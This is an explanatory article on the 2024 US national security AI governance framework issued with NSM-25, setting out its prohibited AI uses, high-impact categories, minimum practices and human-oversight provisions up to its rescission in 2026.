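# Human oversight in the 2024 US national security AI framework

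## What the 2024 framework was and whom it bound

The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* set rules for how US defence, intelligence and other security agencies could use artificial intelligence (AI). The White House issued it on 24 October 2024 alongside President Joe Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a presidential directive usually called NSM-25. The framework prohibited certain uses of AI, required safeguards for others, and made particular officials in each agency answerable for both. Many of its provisions specified what a person had to do, such as check an output or approve an action. It lasted until 5 June 2026, when President Donald Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*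 (2026).

### Origins

The framework goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order covered AI across the federal government and in parts of the private sector, but left military and intelligence uses for separate treatment. Section 4.8 gave the national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy 270 days to run an interagency process and submit a draft memorandum to the President. The memorandum had to require specific risk-management practices for national security uses that might affect the rights or safety of "United States persons" (roughly, citizens and permanent residents) and, in some contexts, of foreigners.

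The 270-day deadline for the draft fell on 26 July 2024. Biden signed the finished memorandum three months later, twelve days before the presidential election.

Most of NSM-25 has little to do with oversight. It covers visas for AI specialists, computing infrastructure, the testing of commercial models and cooperation with allies, and a classified annex covers further matters. The rules on agencies' own conduct come from section 4.2, which ordered a separate public document, the framework, and set its title and minimum contents. The framework had to include a list of prohibited activities, a category of "high impact" activities with minimum safeguards, an annual inventory, a waiver process, training and whistleblower protections. Section 4.2 named no prohibited activities itself. Biden left the list to the National Security Council's Deputies Committee, which had to approve the framework.

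### Why there were two rulebooks

Civilian agencies had received their own rules almost seven months earlier. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a memorandum known as M-24-10, directed them to follow minimum practices whenever AI might affect the public's rights or safety. Shalanda Young was then director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. The memorandum does not cover AI that is part of a "national security system", the legal term for government information systems that serve intelligence, military command, weapons and similar missions.

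OMB published a draft of M-24-10 in November 2023 and received 208 submissions. A number of commenters thought the definition of a national security system was too broad. They feared that an agency could use the carve-out to exempt a system from the civilian rules by citing a trivial security purpose, and they named law enforcement and immigration as areas where this might happen. Others asked for clarity about systems that serve both civilian and national security purposes, or opposed any exemption for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

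OMB's reply, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), left the exemption for national security systems unchanged. Legally, OMB had no choice, because Executive Order 14110 had expressly excluded those systems from OMB's guidance and reserved them for the coming memorandum. The reply added that federal law limits the grounds for the "national security system" label and that an agency should not apply it lightly. This is less reassuring, because the agency that stands to gain from the label still decides which systems receive it.

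The framework placed every federal use of AI under either M-24-10 and its successors or the framework itself, so on paper no use could fall between the two sets of rules. The words "and its successors" became relevant in April 2025, when OMB replaced M-24-10 with a new memorandum, M-25-21.

The two rulebooks were similar, as NSM-25 had required, but each was stricter in some respects. The law firm Covington, summarising them shortly after the November 2024 election, noted that the framework listed categorical prohibitions, while the civilian rules had none. The civilian rules, however, required most agencies to post an inventory of their AI uses on their websites, while agencies under the framework sent theirs to the national security adviser.

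### What counts as a national security system

The definition sits in section 3552(b)(6) of Title 44, among the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security. It takes in any information system that an agency or its contractor runs if the system's function, operation or use:

- involves intelligence activities;
- involves code-making or code-breaking related to national security;
- involves command and control of military forces;
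- involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon; or
- is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions.

A system also qualifies, whatever its function, if the government keeps it classified at all times in the interest of national defence or foreign policy.

The last category on the statute's list includes systems critical to a military mission but excludes routine business applications such as payroll, even though an army base cannot function for long without paying its staff. If the base's pay office adds an AI tool that flags suspicious overtime claims, the civilian rules govern the tool. The exception applies only to that category. An intelligence agency that keeps its payroll on a permanently classified network is running a national security system, so the same overtime tool on that network came under the framework.

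The rules for an AI product depended on the system it was used in, and two offices could buy identical software but have to follow different rules. The framework covered only the part of a system that relied on AI, so one AI feature in a large logistics database did not bring the whole database under it.

The commenters had reason to worry about immigration. The framework's lists of prohibited and high-impact uses both include decisions on a person's immigration classification, which suggests that its drafters expected national security systems to be used in immigration.

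### Whom it bound and what it left out

NSM-25 defined a "covered agency" as any member of the Intelligence Community, and any other federal agency when it used AI as a component of a national security system. The framework listed eight officials whose organisations it bound: the Secretaries of Defense, Homeland Security, Energy, State, the Treasury and Commerce, the Attorney General, and the Director of National Intelligence, who acted for the eighteen organisations of the Intelligence Community. It also automatically included the head of any other agency with AI in a national security system. The framework applied to AI that contractors or others developed or used on the government's behalf, but the agency was responsible for compliance.

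NSM-25 exempted the Executive Office of the President. Covington also lists the Government Accountability Office and the Federal Election Commission as exempt, but neither is likely to run much military AI. The exemption for the President's office matters more because the National Security Council's staff work there. The national security adviser received the agencies' inventories, lists and waiver reports, but the adviser's own staff could use AI without following the rules they monitored.

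A footnote in the framework removed six kinds of activity from its reach:

- regulation of how people outside government use AI;
- evaluation of a company's AI because the company is a target of enforcement or national security action;
- work on general standards for measuring and testing AI;
- basic and applied research, unless its purpose is to develop a particular application for the agency;
- evaluation of a vendor or product solely in order to decide whether to buy it; and
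- use of AI under controlled conditions to carry out the testing that the framework itself required.

Each exclusion has an obvious reason. For example, an agency can hardly complete a full risk assessment of a product before looking at it. But the footnote excluded these activities from the whole framework, including its prohibitions. An agency could therefore test software for reading people's emotions, a use the framework mostly banned, as long as it was only deciding whether to buy the software and did not use it in its operations. The research exclusion was looser, because "applied research" can be close to deployment. It did not cover work on a particular agency application, but the agency itself had to judge when a project had reached that stage.

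Weapons fell partly under separate rules. For AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, the framework deferred to Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the department first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023.

### The four pillars

The framework had four parts, called pillars. Pillar I prohibited some uses of AI and classed others as high-impact, meaning that their output served as a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks. Pillar II set twelve minimum practices for high-impact uses, from a risk assessment before deployment to periodic human review afterwards, with additional ones for AI that affects federal employees. Pillar III required agencies to inventory their high-impact uses, manage their data and appoint officials to oversee both. Pillar IV covered training, and policies for holding people to account when something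 went wrong.

### In the loop and on the loop

In discussions of human control over AI, a human is "in the loop" when a system cannot complete an action until a person has acted or approved. A human is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene.

Suppose that the pay office automates its payments. If the software prepares each transfer and waits for a clerk to approve it, the clerk is in the loop, and no money moves while the clerk is away. If transfers go out on schedule while the clerk watches a screen with a stop button, the clerk is on the loop, and payments continue even if the clerk leaves. Both phrases describe the clerk's position, not how well the clerk does the job, so a clerk who approves four hundred transfers an hour without reading them is still in the loop.

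The framework used "in the loop" once, in its prohibition concerning nuclear weapons, without defining it, and never used "on the loop". It described human involvement in other uses of AI with less exact terms, such as "oversight" and "human consideration", which could fit either arrangement.

### Legal force

The framework was an instruction from the top of the executive branch to the agencies below. Its authority came from NSM-25, which had the same legal weight as an executive order. This is the settled view of the Justice Department's legal advisers, set out in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000). The opinion also concludes that, unless its text provides otherwise, a directive remains in force after a new president takes office until a president acts on it.

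Some passages of the framework only encourage, but its prohibitions and minimum practices use "shall" and "must", and an official who ignored them was disobeying the President. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) understates this when it describes the framework as offering "high-level recommendations".

People outside the executive branch could do little if an agency disobeyed the framework. Both NSM-25 and the framework included the standard clause that they created no right enforceable against the government in court. If an agency wrongly classed someone as a security threat with the help of an AI system it had never tested, that person could not sue over the missing test. They would have needed a claim under the Constitution or a statute, which the framework would not have strengthened. The American Civil Liberties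 Union objected at the time that the agencies were being "left to police themselves", as Parrish and colleagues reported.

The rules were also easy to change. The Deputies Committee, where the second-ranking officials of the main security departments settle policy below Cabinet level, could amend them at a meeting. Congress did not have to approve the change, and the president did not have to sign it if the amended framework still had the minimum contents required by NSM-25. NSM-25 required a list of prohibitions but did not specify any of them, so the committee could have reworded or dropped any single entry.

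The framework tied amendments to National Security Memorandum 2, the February 2021 order that set up Biden's National Security Council system (Bellinger, *National Security Memorandum 2*, 2021). Trump revoked that order on his first day in office (White House, *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees*, 2025). This left the amendment procedure tied to a revoked order, but it probably made no practical difference, because NSM-25 allowed for "any successor process" and Trump's order kept a Deputies Committee. The committee's regular members include the deputy heads of State, the Treasury, Defense, Justice and Energy. The framework bound all five departments, so the power to loosen the rules lay largely with the organisations that had to follow them.

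### The deadlines

The framework is undated, and its deadlines run from its issuance. The calendar below lists those deadlines and the related ones in NSM-25, counted from 24 October 2024, the day the White House released both documents.

| Day | Date | What fell due |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 October 2024 | Prohibitions in force, with no grace period |
| 45 | 8 December 2024 | Coordination group of Chief AI Officers from the main security agencies |
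| 60 | 23 December 2024 | A Chief AI Officer and an AI governance board in every covered agency |
| 88 | 20 January 2025 | *Change of administration* |
| 150 | 23 March 2025 | Minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI in national security systems |
| 180 | 22 April 2025 | Minimum practices for high-impact uses; each department's own guidance |
| 270 | 21 July 2025 | Data management policies; first progress reports to the President |

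The deadlines that fell within Biden's term concerned appointments and committees. Even these added few duties for departments such as State and Energy, because M-24-10 had already required them to designate a Chief AI Officer, the senior official who both promotes AI and manages its risks, by 27 May 2024.

Agencies did not have to follow any of the framework's twelve minimum practices for high-impact AI systems until 22 April 2025. The departments' own guidance on AI risk was due the same day, so an office that waited for it might have had no time to prepare. By then Trump had been president for 92 days. Whether the practices took hold depended on his administration, which had not written them and could withdraw them at any time. The progress reports due in July 2025 would also go to him.

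## The prohibited uses

Pillar I of the framework opened with two general rules. Agencies had to refrain from any use of AI that broke domestic or international law, and from any use that posed "unacceptable levels of risk", a phrase the framework did not define. Nine specific prohibitions followed. In plain words, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* forbade agencies to use AI "with the intent or purpose to":

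1. profile, target or track people "based solely on" their exercise of legally protected rights, such as free speech and assembly;
2. "unlawfully" suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer;
3. "unlawfully" disadvantage someone because of ethnicity, national origin, race, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or religion;
4. detect, measure or infer a person's emotional state from data about that person, except for "a lawful and justified reason";
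5. infer a person's religion, ethnicity, race, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or politics "relying solely on" biometric data (measurements of the body, such as a face or a voice);
6. estimate the civilian harm from a planned strike without rigorous testing of the system and oversight by trained staff responsible for the estimate;
7. make the "final determination" of a person's immigration classification, including asylum, or of their admission to the United States;
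8. produce and circulate reports or intelligence analysis "based solely on AI outputs" without "sufficient warnings" to the reader; or
9. remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to the President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

The bans on tracking, suppression and discrimination concern an agency's purpose, whatever tool it uses. The bans on inferring emotions and on inferring traits from biometrics concern a technique. The other four are in effect rules about human roles. They allow AI to take part in a task as long as a person does a particular job or, for intelligence reports, as long as the reader knows that no person did that job.

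*Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) notes that no agency could get a waiver for any of the nine prohibited uses. Department heads could not remove prohibitions, but they could add some for their own organisations and had to publish the additions, except for any classified details.

### Bans on a purpose

The words "with the intent or purpose to" applied to the whole list, but they matter most for discrimination. An agency that uses software to screen applicants for security clearances would break the ban if managers set it to mark down Muslims, but not if the software learned to do so from decades of biased decisions without anyone intending it. In the second case the agency may still have broken the law, and the general rule at the top of Pillar I covered such violations. The minimum practices also required agencies to look for and reduce harmful bias in high-impact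 uses, which is a weaker duty than a prohibition.

Thompson Chengeta, a professor of international law, raised a related objection to the Political Declaration on military AI, a US-led international statement that the framework told military users to follow. The declaration refers to minimising "unintended bias". In a collection of expert reactions on the legal website Just Security, Chengeta argued that human rights law requires states to eliminate discrimination, and that the test should be whether a technology may produce discrimination, regardless of intent.

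The word "unlawfully" limited two of the bans to conduct that was already illegal. An agency that used AI to identify a detainee's calls to a lawyer, so that guards could cut them off, would have broken the ban on burdening the right to counsel, but cutting off the calls would have violated that right even without AI. An agency could still use AI to search a former intelligence officer's memoir for secrets before publication, because courts have accepted such reviews even though they burden speech.

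Part of the list also repeated an earlier presidential order. The White House's *Executive Order on Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022) barred agencies from intercepting communications to suppress dissent, restrict the right to counsel or disadvantage people by ethnicity, race or gender. The wording of its ban on suppressing dissent is stricter than the framework's because it does not include the word "unlawfully". However, the framework covered any kind of data and applied to agencies that do not intercept communications.

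Because these bans overlapped with existing law, losing them mattered less when Trump rescinded the framework in June 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 offered no comparable framework. But the laws against suppressing speech still apply to agencies.

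The ban on tracking people had a different weakness. It would have barred an agency from using AI to list everyone who had posted in support of a lawful strike, simply because they had posted. It would not have applied if the agency listed only those supporters who had also visited a particular country, however innocent the visit. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told Just Security that agencies "can typically point to some factor in addition to speech". Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote there that an extra reason will do, "however vague or unfounded", and that intelligence work at the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI had long shown how easily agencies get around such limits.

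Neither described a specific case of this, but the framework's wording supports them, since it set no minimum standard for the other reason. Some limit of this kind is hard to avoid, because people under investigation for serious crimes also post opinions and go to meetings, and a ban on any tracking that took account of speech would have shielded them too. However, the drafters could have required the other reason to be strong enough to justify the tracking by itself, which a trip abroad would not have been.

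### Bans on a technique

The ban on inferring emotions had the loosest exception on the list. An agency could still infer them for any "lawful and justified reason". The framework's one example was supporting the health of government staff who consent, so an agency could use a wristband to measure stress in pilots who had agreed to wear it. A manager who used software to analyze staff video calls for signs of dislike toward the agency's leadership would have broken the ban, unless there was a lawful and justified reason for doing so.

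Interrogation is a harder case because an agency might well argue that software for detecting fear in a suspect's voice is lawful and justified. The framework gave the health of consenting staff only as an example of a lawful and justified reason, so the exception could extend to people who had not consented. It also did not specify who decided what was justified. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's earlier *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, noted this caveat in Just Security but still thought it encouraging that emotion detection was on the list at all.

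The biometric ban had no exception, but it applied only to inferences based "solely" on biometric data. It protected people from an unreliable method but did not stop the government from working out their religion in other ways. The ban covered software that estimates a traveller's religion from a photograph, but not software that also uses the traveller's surname. An agency could also ignore the photograph and use phone records that show a visit to the same mosque every Friday, which would probably be more accurate and would be more intrusive.

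The ban also did not stop an agency from owning software with the forbidden capability. Border staff could use a face-matching product to compare travellers with their passport photos even if the product could also estimate ethnicity. They would have broken the ban only by using the product to estimate ethnicity.

### Immigration decisions

The framework barred AI from making the final determination of someone's immigration classification. AI could inform that determination, but this counted as a high-impact use and was subject to the minimum practices.

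The ban covered favourable decisions as well as refusals, so a system that granted or refused an asylum claim by itself would have broken it. An automatic passport gate that admitted travellers without an officer's decision would probably have broken it too. But a system could recommend a refusal for an officer to sign, and the ban did not specify how much of the file the officer had to read first. An officer who followed every recommendation for a year would still, formally, have made the final determinations. Any protection against this had to come from the minimum practices, which included measures against overreliance on AI.

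The ban on using AI to "adjudicate or otherwise render a final determination" also left unclear what counted as "final". If software issued the first refusal and a human judge heard any appeal, the applicant's lawyer could argue that "adjudicate" covers every decision on a claim, including the first. The agency's lawyer could reply that "otherwise" makes adjudication just one way of reaching a final determination, and that a refusal open to appeal is not final. The applicant's reading seems closer to the point of the rule, since under the agency's reading people who never appeal would have only the software's decision.

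The ban applied only to national security systems, so the framework could forbid an automated refusal on one government network that the civilian rules allowed, with safeguards, on another.

### Intelligence reports

The rule on intelligence reports let an agency use AI to write and circulate a report with no human author, as long as the agency disclosed this to readers. Liang also reads the rule as conditional permission.

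The framework required the warning to enable readers to recognise that the report was based solely on AI outputs. A banner across the first page would presumably have met this requirement, but a note in the file's metadata, where no reader would look, would not have.

The high-impact list had a matching entry for AI as the "sole means" of producing and circulating finished intelligence, which is analysis ready for policymakers rather than raw reporting. A wholly AI-written assessment for the Secretary of State therefore needed both the warning and the minimum practices. But the minimum practices began six months after the prohibitions, so at first an agency could circulate such assessments with only the warning. Once the practices applied, a Chief AI Officer could waive one of them, but not the warning.

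The two entries also differed in what they covered. If an analyst wrote a report by hand but took everything in it from AI-generated summaries, the report was arguably "based solely on AI outputs" and needed a warning, although AI was not the sole means of producing it. If AI drafted a ten-page report and an analyst added one paragraph from another source, the framework did not require a warning.

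The intelligence agencies' own policy went further. *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence dated 17 January 2025, required agencies to tell recipients when data was "produced or substantially influenced" by their AI. That would include the ten-page report with one human paragraph. But the directive waived this notice when operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevented it. The framework had no such exception for reports based solely on AI, and the directive adopted the framework's restrictions, so agencies presumably still had to label those reports.

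One agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), has described its label in public. The NGA analyses satellite and aerial images, and in June 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that it now put a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) around fully automated products. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported that the label also shows whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product, or both. Software writes the label from the details of each product, so staff cannot forget to add it, but nobody has to check that it is right. The agency would not release the label's full text, and it is not publicly known whether the framework prompted the label.

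The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has disclosed less. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The report was generated in 2025, when the CIA had more than 300 AI projects. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described a report with no human involvement. Neither article mentions a warning to the report's readers. The framework required one if Semafor is right, but may not have if an analyst contributed material to the report.

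Ellis also announced AI "coworkers" that would help analysts draft key judgments and edit their text. The framework's warning rule would not have applied to a report an analyst wrote with such help, although the directive's wider test might have.

### The use of force

The prohibitions on casualty estimates and nuclear weapons also depended on what people did. A planner who took a civilian casualty estimate from an untested model would have broken the first ban, but a trained estimator overseeing a rigorously tested model would not have. The nuclear ban covered software that would pass on a president's launch order with no person involved, but not software that schedules maintenance at missile silos.

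### What civil-liberties groups had asked for

Three months before the framework appeared, twelve organisations, including the ACLU and EPIC, and three individual experts wrote to the White House about the coming memorandum. Their letter, which the Brennan Center (2024) published, listed uses of AI they considered so dangerous that the government should ban or heavily restrict them. The table compares their list with the framework.

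| Use named in the letter | Treatment in the framework |
|---|---|
| Mass surveillance, including biometric surveillance | No general ban; real-time identification or tracking by biometrics alone, for military or police action, was high-impact |
| Selecting targets for strikes | No entry by that name; conditions on casualty estimates |
| Sentiment analysis and emotion recognition | Ban on inferring emotion, except for a "lawful and justified reason" |
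| Profiling and risk scoring | Ban only on profiling based solely on protected rights; classing someone as a security threat was high-impact |
| Tracking protected activities, including speech | Ban only if based solely on those activities |
| Predictive policing and social media monitoring | High-impact in the United States, or if the use affected US persons or immigration |
| Immigration enforcement | Ban on final determinations of status or entry; AI that influenced them was high-impact |

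The groups got more of what they wanted from the high-impact list than from the prohibitions. The letter had accepted heavy restriction as an alternative to a ban, so this was only a partial defeat, but much depended on the quality of the safeguards and on the agencies applying them. Patel found most of the prohibitions "very narrowly scoped" and called the high-impact rules "more interesting".

Toomey welcomed the bans on final immigration decisions and on unlawfully burdening speech, but thought the qualifiers weakened the list as a whole. In a press release that Liang quotes, the ACLU complained of "few substantive safeguards on a wide range of AI-driven activities". EPIC's *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024) concentrated on enforcement, criticising the lack of clear independent oversight and the thin detail on public reporting, and did not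 object to the wording of the bans.

Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned by contrast in Just Security that China would not observe American limits. He wanted the government to keep reviewing the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses so that they did not "unduly" limit national security work.

### The drafters' case for a list

The Biden administration argued that prohibitions would speed up the adoption of AI. Its officials thought that staff who did not know what the rules allowed would avoid using AI. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), held the day before the release, one official said the government had already seen agencies experiment less when they lacked legal and policy clarity.

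Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, told officers and civil servants at the National Defense University that "uncertainty breeds caution". He compared the framework to early railway safety standards, which enabled trains to run faster (Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). The comparison fits the minimum practices, with their testing and monitoring, better than it fits the prohibitions, because a ban on using AI to suppress free speech does not make any other AI system more reliable.

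Sullivan said that Biden had pressed the staff for two or three months on how they could be confident that agencies would follow the standards in a crisis (Breaking Defense, *Clear guardrails mean faster progress on AI*, 2024).

The argument from clarity is plausible, but the officials gave no example of a project that uncertainty had delayed, and the argument works only if the rules are clear. Some rules were clear, since an analyst can see whether a report has a label, and an immigration officer knows whether a person or a program made the decision. But few analysts could judge alone whether a burden on speech was unlawful or a reason for measuring emotion was justified. The officials themselves expected legal questions to remain, and told reporters that a group of government lawyers was working on new ones as they arose.

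One official described the prohibitions as "not surprising". If staff already assumed that they could not use AI to suppress free speech, a written ban removed little doubt. The rule on intelligence reports clarified more, because it allowed agencies to circulate analysis with no human author and specified what they had to do first.

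## How a use was classed as high-impact

The framework allowed most of the AI uses that worried its critics, as long as agencies treated them as high-impact and followed the twelve minimum practices. A use was high-impact if it met a general definition, and was presumed to be if AI played a large enough part in one of seven listed activities. For other uses, the framework only encouraged agencies to follow the practices, and agencies did not have to include those uses in their annual inventory for the national security adviser.

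### The definition and the presumption

The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* defined a use of AI as high-impact if the AI's output served as "a principal basis for a decision or action" that could create or worsen significant risks. These could be risks to safety, privacy, national security, people's rights and liberties, democratic values or international norms. Agencies had to check every existing or planned use of AI against this definition.

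The presumption applied when AI "controls or significantly influences" the outcome of a listed activity. An agency did not have to find a risk first, because the drafters had already decided these activities were risky. The presumption also covered AI that played a smaller role than the definition required. A former employer's reference, for example, can significantly influence a close hiring decision that rests mainly on the interview.

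The definition covered unlisted uses, including unforeseen ones. For example, attributing cyberattacks was not a listed activity. But if software attributed a cyberattack to a foreign government and US officials retaliated mainly because of its finding, the use would meet the definition, because a mistake could start a conflict with the wrong country. The use would still qualify if the officials had a second important source, because the definition required only "a" principal basis and a decision can have several. The framework did not explain how much weight made a basis "principal" or an influence "significant".

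Both phrases came from M-24-10, the civilian rules. Commenters on the draft had complained that its definitions covered harmless uses, and OMB tightened the wording. The Security Industry Association's *What Security Companies Need to Know About the New OMB Guidance* (2024) noted that "principal basis" made the final rules narrower than the draft. The draft's list had also applied whenever an agency "used" AI for a listed purpose, however slight the AI's influence.

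Some commenters wanted OMB to provide a complete list of high-risk uses, and others wanted tiers of risk like those in the European Union's AI Act. OMB replied that it had combined a definition with an open-ended list because the government has too many different missions for a complete list and because risk depends heavily on context. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to military and intelligence work.

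### The seven activities

The framework did not give a separate reason for listing each activity. The right-hand column below gives an example of what could go wrong.

| Listed activity | Example of the danger |
|---|---|
| Tracking or identifying people in real time, by biometrics alone, for military or police action | Police arrest the wrong person because of a false face match |
| Classing someone as a terrorist, insider threat or other national security threat, to inform decisions that could affect their safety, liberty, job, immigration status, entry or constitutional rights | An innocent person loses a job or cannot enter the country |
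| Determining a person's immigration classification or admission | An officer follows a bad recommendation and sends a refugee back to danger |
| Any activity in Appendix I of M-24-10, if it occurs in the United States, affects US persons or bears on immigration or entry | A faulty system cuts off a city's power |
| Designing, developing, testing, managing or decommissioning sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials or systems that might unintentionally be usable as weapons | A model for vaccine research designs a more dangerous virus |
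| Deploying malicious software that lets AI, without human oversight, rewrite code unpredictably, spread, or damage critical infrastructure | Code aimed at a military network spreads to a hospital |
| Using AI as the sole means of producing and circulating finished intelligence | Policymakers act on an error that an analyst would have caught |

The entry on biometrics covered only real-time tracking or identification based solely on biometrics, so it excluded software that searches last week's video for a face and a drone that follows someone by both face and phone signal. Appendix I filled much of this gap for law enforcement in the United States by listing face, iris, fingerprint and gait matching, whether or not the matching was live or used other data. For an operation abroad that affected only foreigners and did not involve immigration, an agency had to use the general definition.

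The appendix has 28 entries, so this one line of the framework added more uses than the other six together. Some, such as screening tenants, have little to do with national security, while others, such as monitoring social media for law enforcement, are much closer to what security agencies do. One entry covers detecting or measuring emotions, so the stress wristband for consenting American pilots was presumptively high-impact even though the framework's ban on inferring emotions allowed it.

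This reliance on the civilian rules caused a problem in April 2025, when OMB rescinded M-24-10 and its appendix. Elsewhere the framework refers to M-24-10's "successor policies", but this entry mentions only the original appendix. An agency could therefore argue that the entry no longer had any content. The better reading is probably that the 2024 list still applied, because OMB had no power to amend the framework, but the text does not settle the question.

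The entry on dangerous materials extended to "chemical and biological data sources", so it could apply to AI that manages a database of virus genomes without any role in laboratory work. Read literally, the entry left out AI that helps to design nuclear warheads, because warheads are meant to be weapons. The general definition would almost certainly have covered that use.

The entry on malicious software covered programs that act "without human oversight". The framework did not forbid these programs, but its minimum practices required "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" of AI-based actions. For code that rewrites itself after release, people would have had to do much of this oversight beforehand, by testing the code and deciding whether to launch it. The entry did not cover a conventional computer virus that runs fixed instructions, however much damage it could do.

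AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons fell under Directive 3000.09 instead.

### An example: scoring travellers

Suppose a border agency runs a tool on a classified network to look for terrorists among people flying to the United States. The tool gives each traveller a score from 0 to 100, based on bookings, past journeys and intelligence records. Each day it passes the fifty highest scores to an analyst, who examines each case and decides whether to class the traveller as a suspected terrorist. Border officers use that classification when deciding whether to admit the person.

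The framework would presume the tool to be high-impact under the entry on classing people as threats, because the tool significantly influences the result by determining which fifty people the analyst considers. This would be so even though the agency might argue that the tool only sorts travellers and the analyst classifies them. The tool would probably also meet the Appendix I entry on immigration-related risk assessments of people who intend to travel to the United States.

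It would probably meet the general definition as well. The score is the only reason the analyst opens a file, and a mistake could be serious. Officers could turn away an innocent traveller because the score was too high, or an attacker could get through with a low score without the analyst ever seeing the case.

Officers might instead choose whom to examine by other means, and the score might be one of ten items in the analyst's file, alongside a visa history and a watchlist check. The score would then probably no longer be a principal basis for the decision, unless analysts look at it first and skim the rest. It could still significantly influence the decision if it changes the outcome in close cases.

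The framework provided no way to measure how much the scores influenced decisions, but an agency could have tested this by giving the same files to two groups of analysts, one with the scores and one without, and comparing their decisions. It could hardly have called the influence insignificant if the scores changed one decision in five, but it would have had a reasonable argument if they changed one in ten thousand.

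Counting the inputs can also mislead. If six of the ten items came from separate AI tools, each tool might meet neither test even though AI largely decided the case. The framework directed agencies to review "each existing or planned use of AI", so an agency could easily assess the six tools one at a time and miss their combined effect.

### Who made the decision

The framework required "agencies" to review each use but did not say which official should do it. The office that wanted the traveller-scoring tool could therefore have made the first, and perhaps only, judgement about it. The Chief AI Officer had to oversee compliance and maintain the inventory of high-impact uses. The agency's AI governance board, which that officer or a designated official chaired, included legal, privacy and civil liberties officials. The Chief AI Officer or the board could have challenged the office's judgement,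 but the framework did not require anyone to approve a finding that a use was not high-impact.

The civilian rules were stricter about exempting listed uses. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could decide that a listed use did not need the safeguards. The officer had to document a risk assessment of the particular system, could not delegate the decision and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency then had to publish a summary, as far as the law allowed.

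M-24-10, the memo for civilian agencies, let them rebut its presumption only if the use did not meet its definitions, which also depended on whether AI was a principal basis for the decision. The framework's word "presumed" suggests that agencies could rebut its presumption too, but it set out no procedure for doing so. If agencies borrowed the civilian test, the presumption protected people less than its broad wording suggests. An agency using a score as one of ten inputs could then admit that the score significantly influenced decisions, but argue that it was not a principal basis and skip all twelve practices.

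Waiving even one practice for a high-impact tool required the Chief AI Officer to make a written determination and report it. But an office could avoid all twelve practices by concluding that the tool was not high-impact, and the framework did not require a written record of that conclusion. Departments could have fixed this imbalance in their own guidance, due in April 2025, by naming someone to decide whether a tool was high-impact.

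### AI that affects federal employees

The framework had a separate category for AI used on the government's own staff. It covered AI whose output was "a significant basis" for a decision with a legal, material or similarly serious effect on a member of the armed forces, a civilian employee or someone with a job offer from the agency. A "significant" basis is presumably a lower threshold than a "principal" one. The framework presumed that AI met the test if it controlled or significantly influenced:

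- hiring decisions, including pay and benefits;
- promotion, demotion or dismissal; or
- findings about job performance, or about physical or mental health.

The definition did not mention contractors' employees. It also left out job applicants who had not received an offer, so it excluded anyone whose application was rejected by software at the first stage, even though the software had influenced a hiring decision. Such an applicant's best argument would have been that the list expressly included hiring.

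AI in this category needed the same twelve practices as high-impact AI, plus four further safeguards from the same date in April 2025. The agency had to:

- consult the workforce and its representatives on the design, development and use of the AI;
- notify the people it affected and obtain their consent;
- tell people when AI had informed an adverse decision about their employment, such as a medical diagnosis or the loss of access to classified information; and
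- provide timely reconsideration by a human, and a possible remedy, if someone wanted to appeal.

The duties to consult, notify and obtain consent applied only "as appropriate". An agency looking for a spy among its staff, for example, would surely have decided that asking for consent was inappropriate. The duty to tell people about adverse decisions was firmer, though it had to be consistent with law, regulation and policy. Human reconsideration was required only "where practicable" and consistent with law.

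Even with these qualifications, employees had more protection than the traveller in the example, who had no right under the framework to notice or appeal after an analyst classed them as a suspected terrorist. If software flagged an employee as a possible insider threat and the employee lost access to classified information partly as a result, the agency normally had to disclose AI's role in the decision. Where practicable, it also had to let a person reconsider the case.

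If the scoring tool had been part of a civilian system, M-24-10 would have required the agency to notify travellers of adverse decisions and offer human reconsideration, where lawful and practicable. Secrecy is an obvious reason to treat national security systems differently, since a warning about the score could help a real terrorist. But a warning could also help a spy inside an agency, and the framework still gave employees safeguards, with qualifications to deal with that risk.

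The framework suggested that oversight officials make sure their agencies could investigate and redress complaints about AI. A traveller might have been able to complain this way, but would first have had to guess that AI was involved.

### Categories that departments added

Department heads had to add high-impact categories, categories for federal personnel and prohibitions "as needed" to suit their own missions. They had to publish new prohibitions, new high-impact categories and any other categories they created for extra oversight, but could put classified details in an annex. The duty to publish did not expressly mention new categories for federal personnel.

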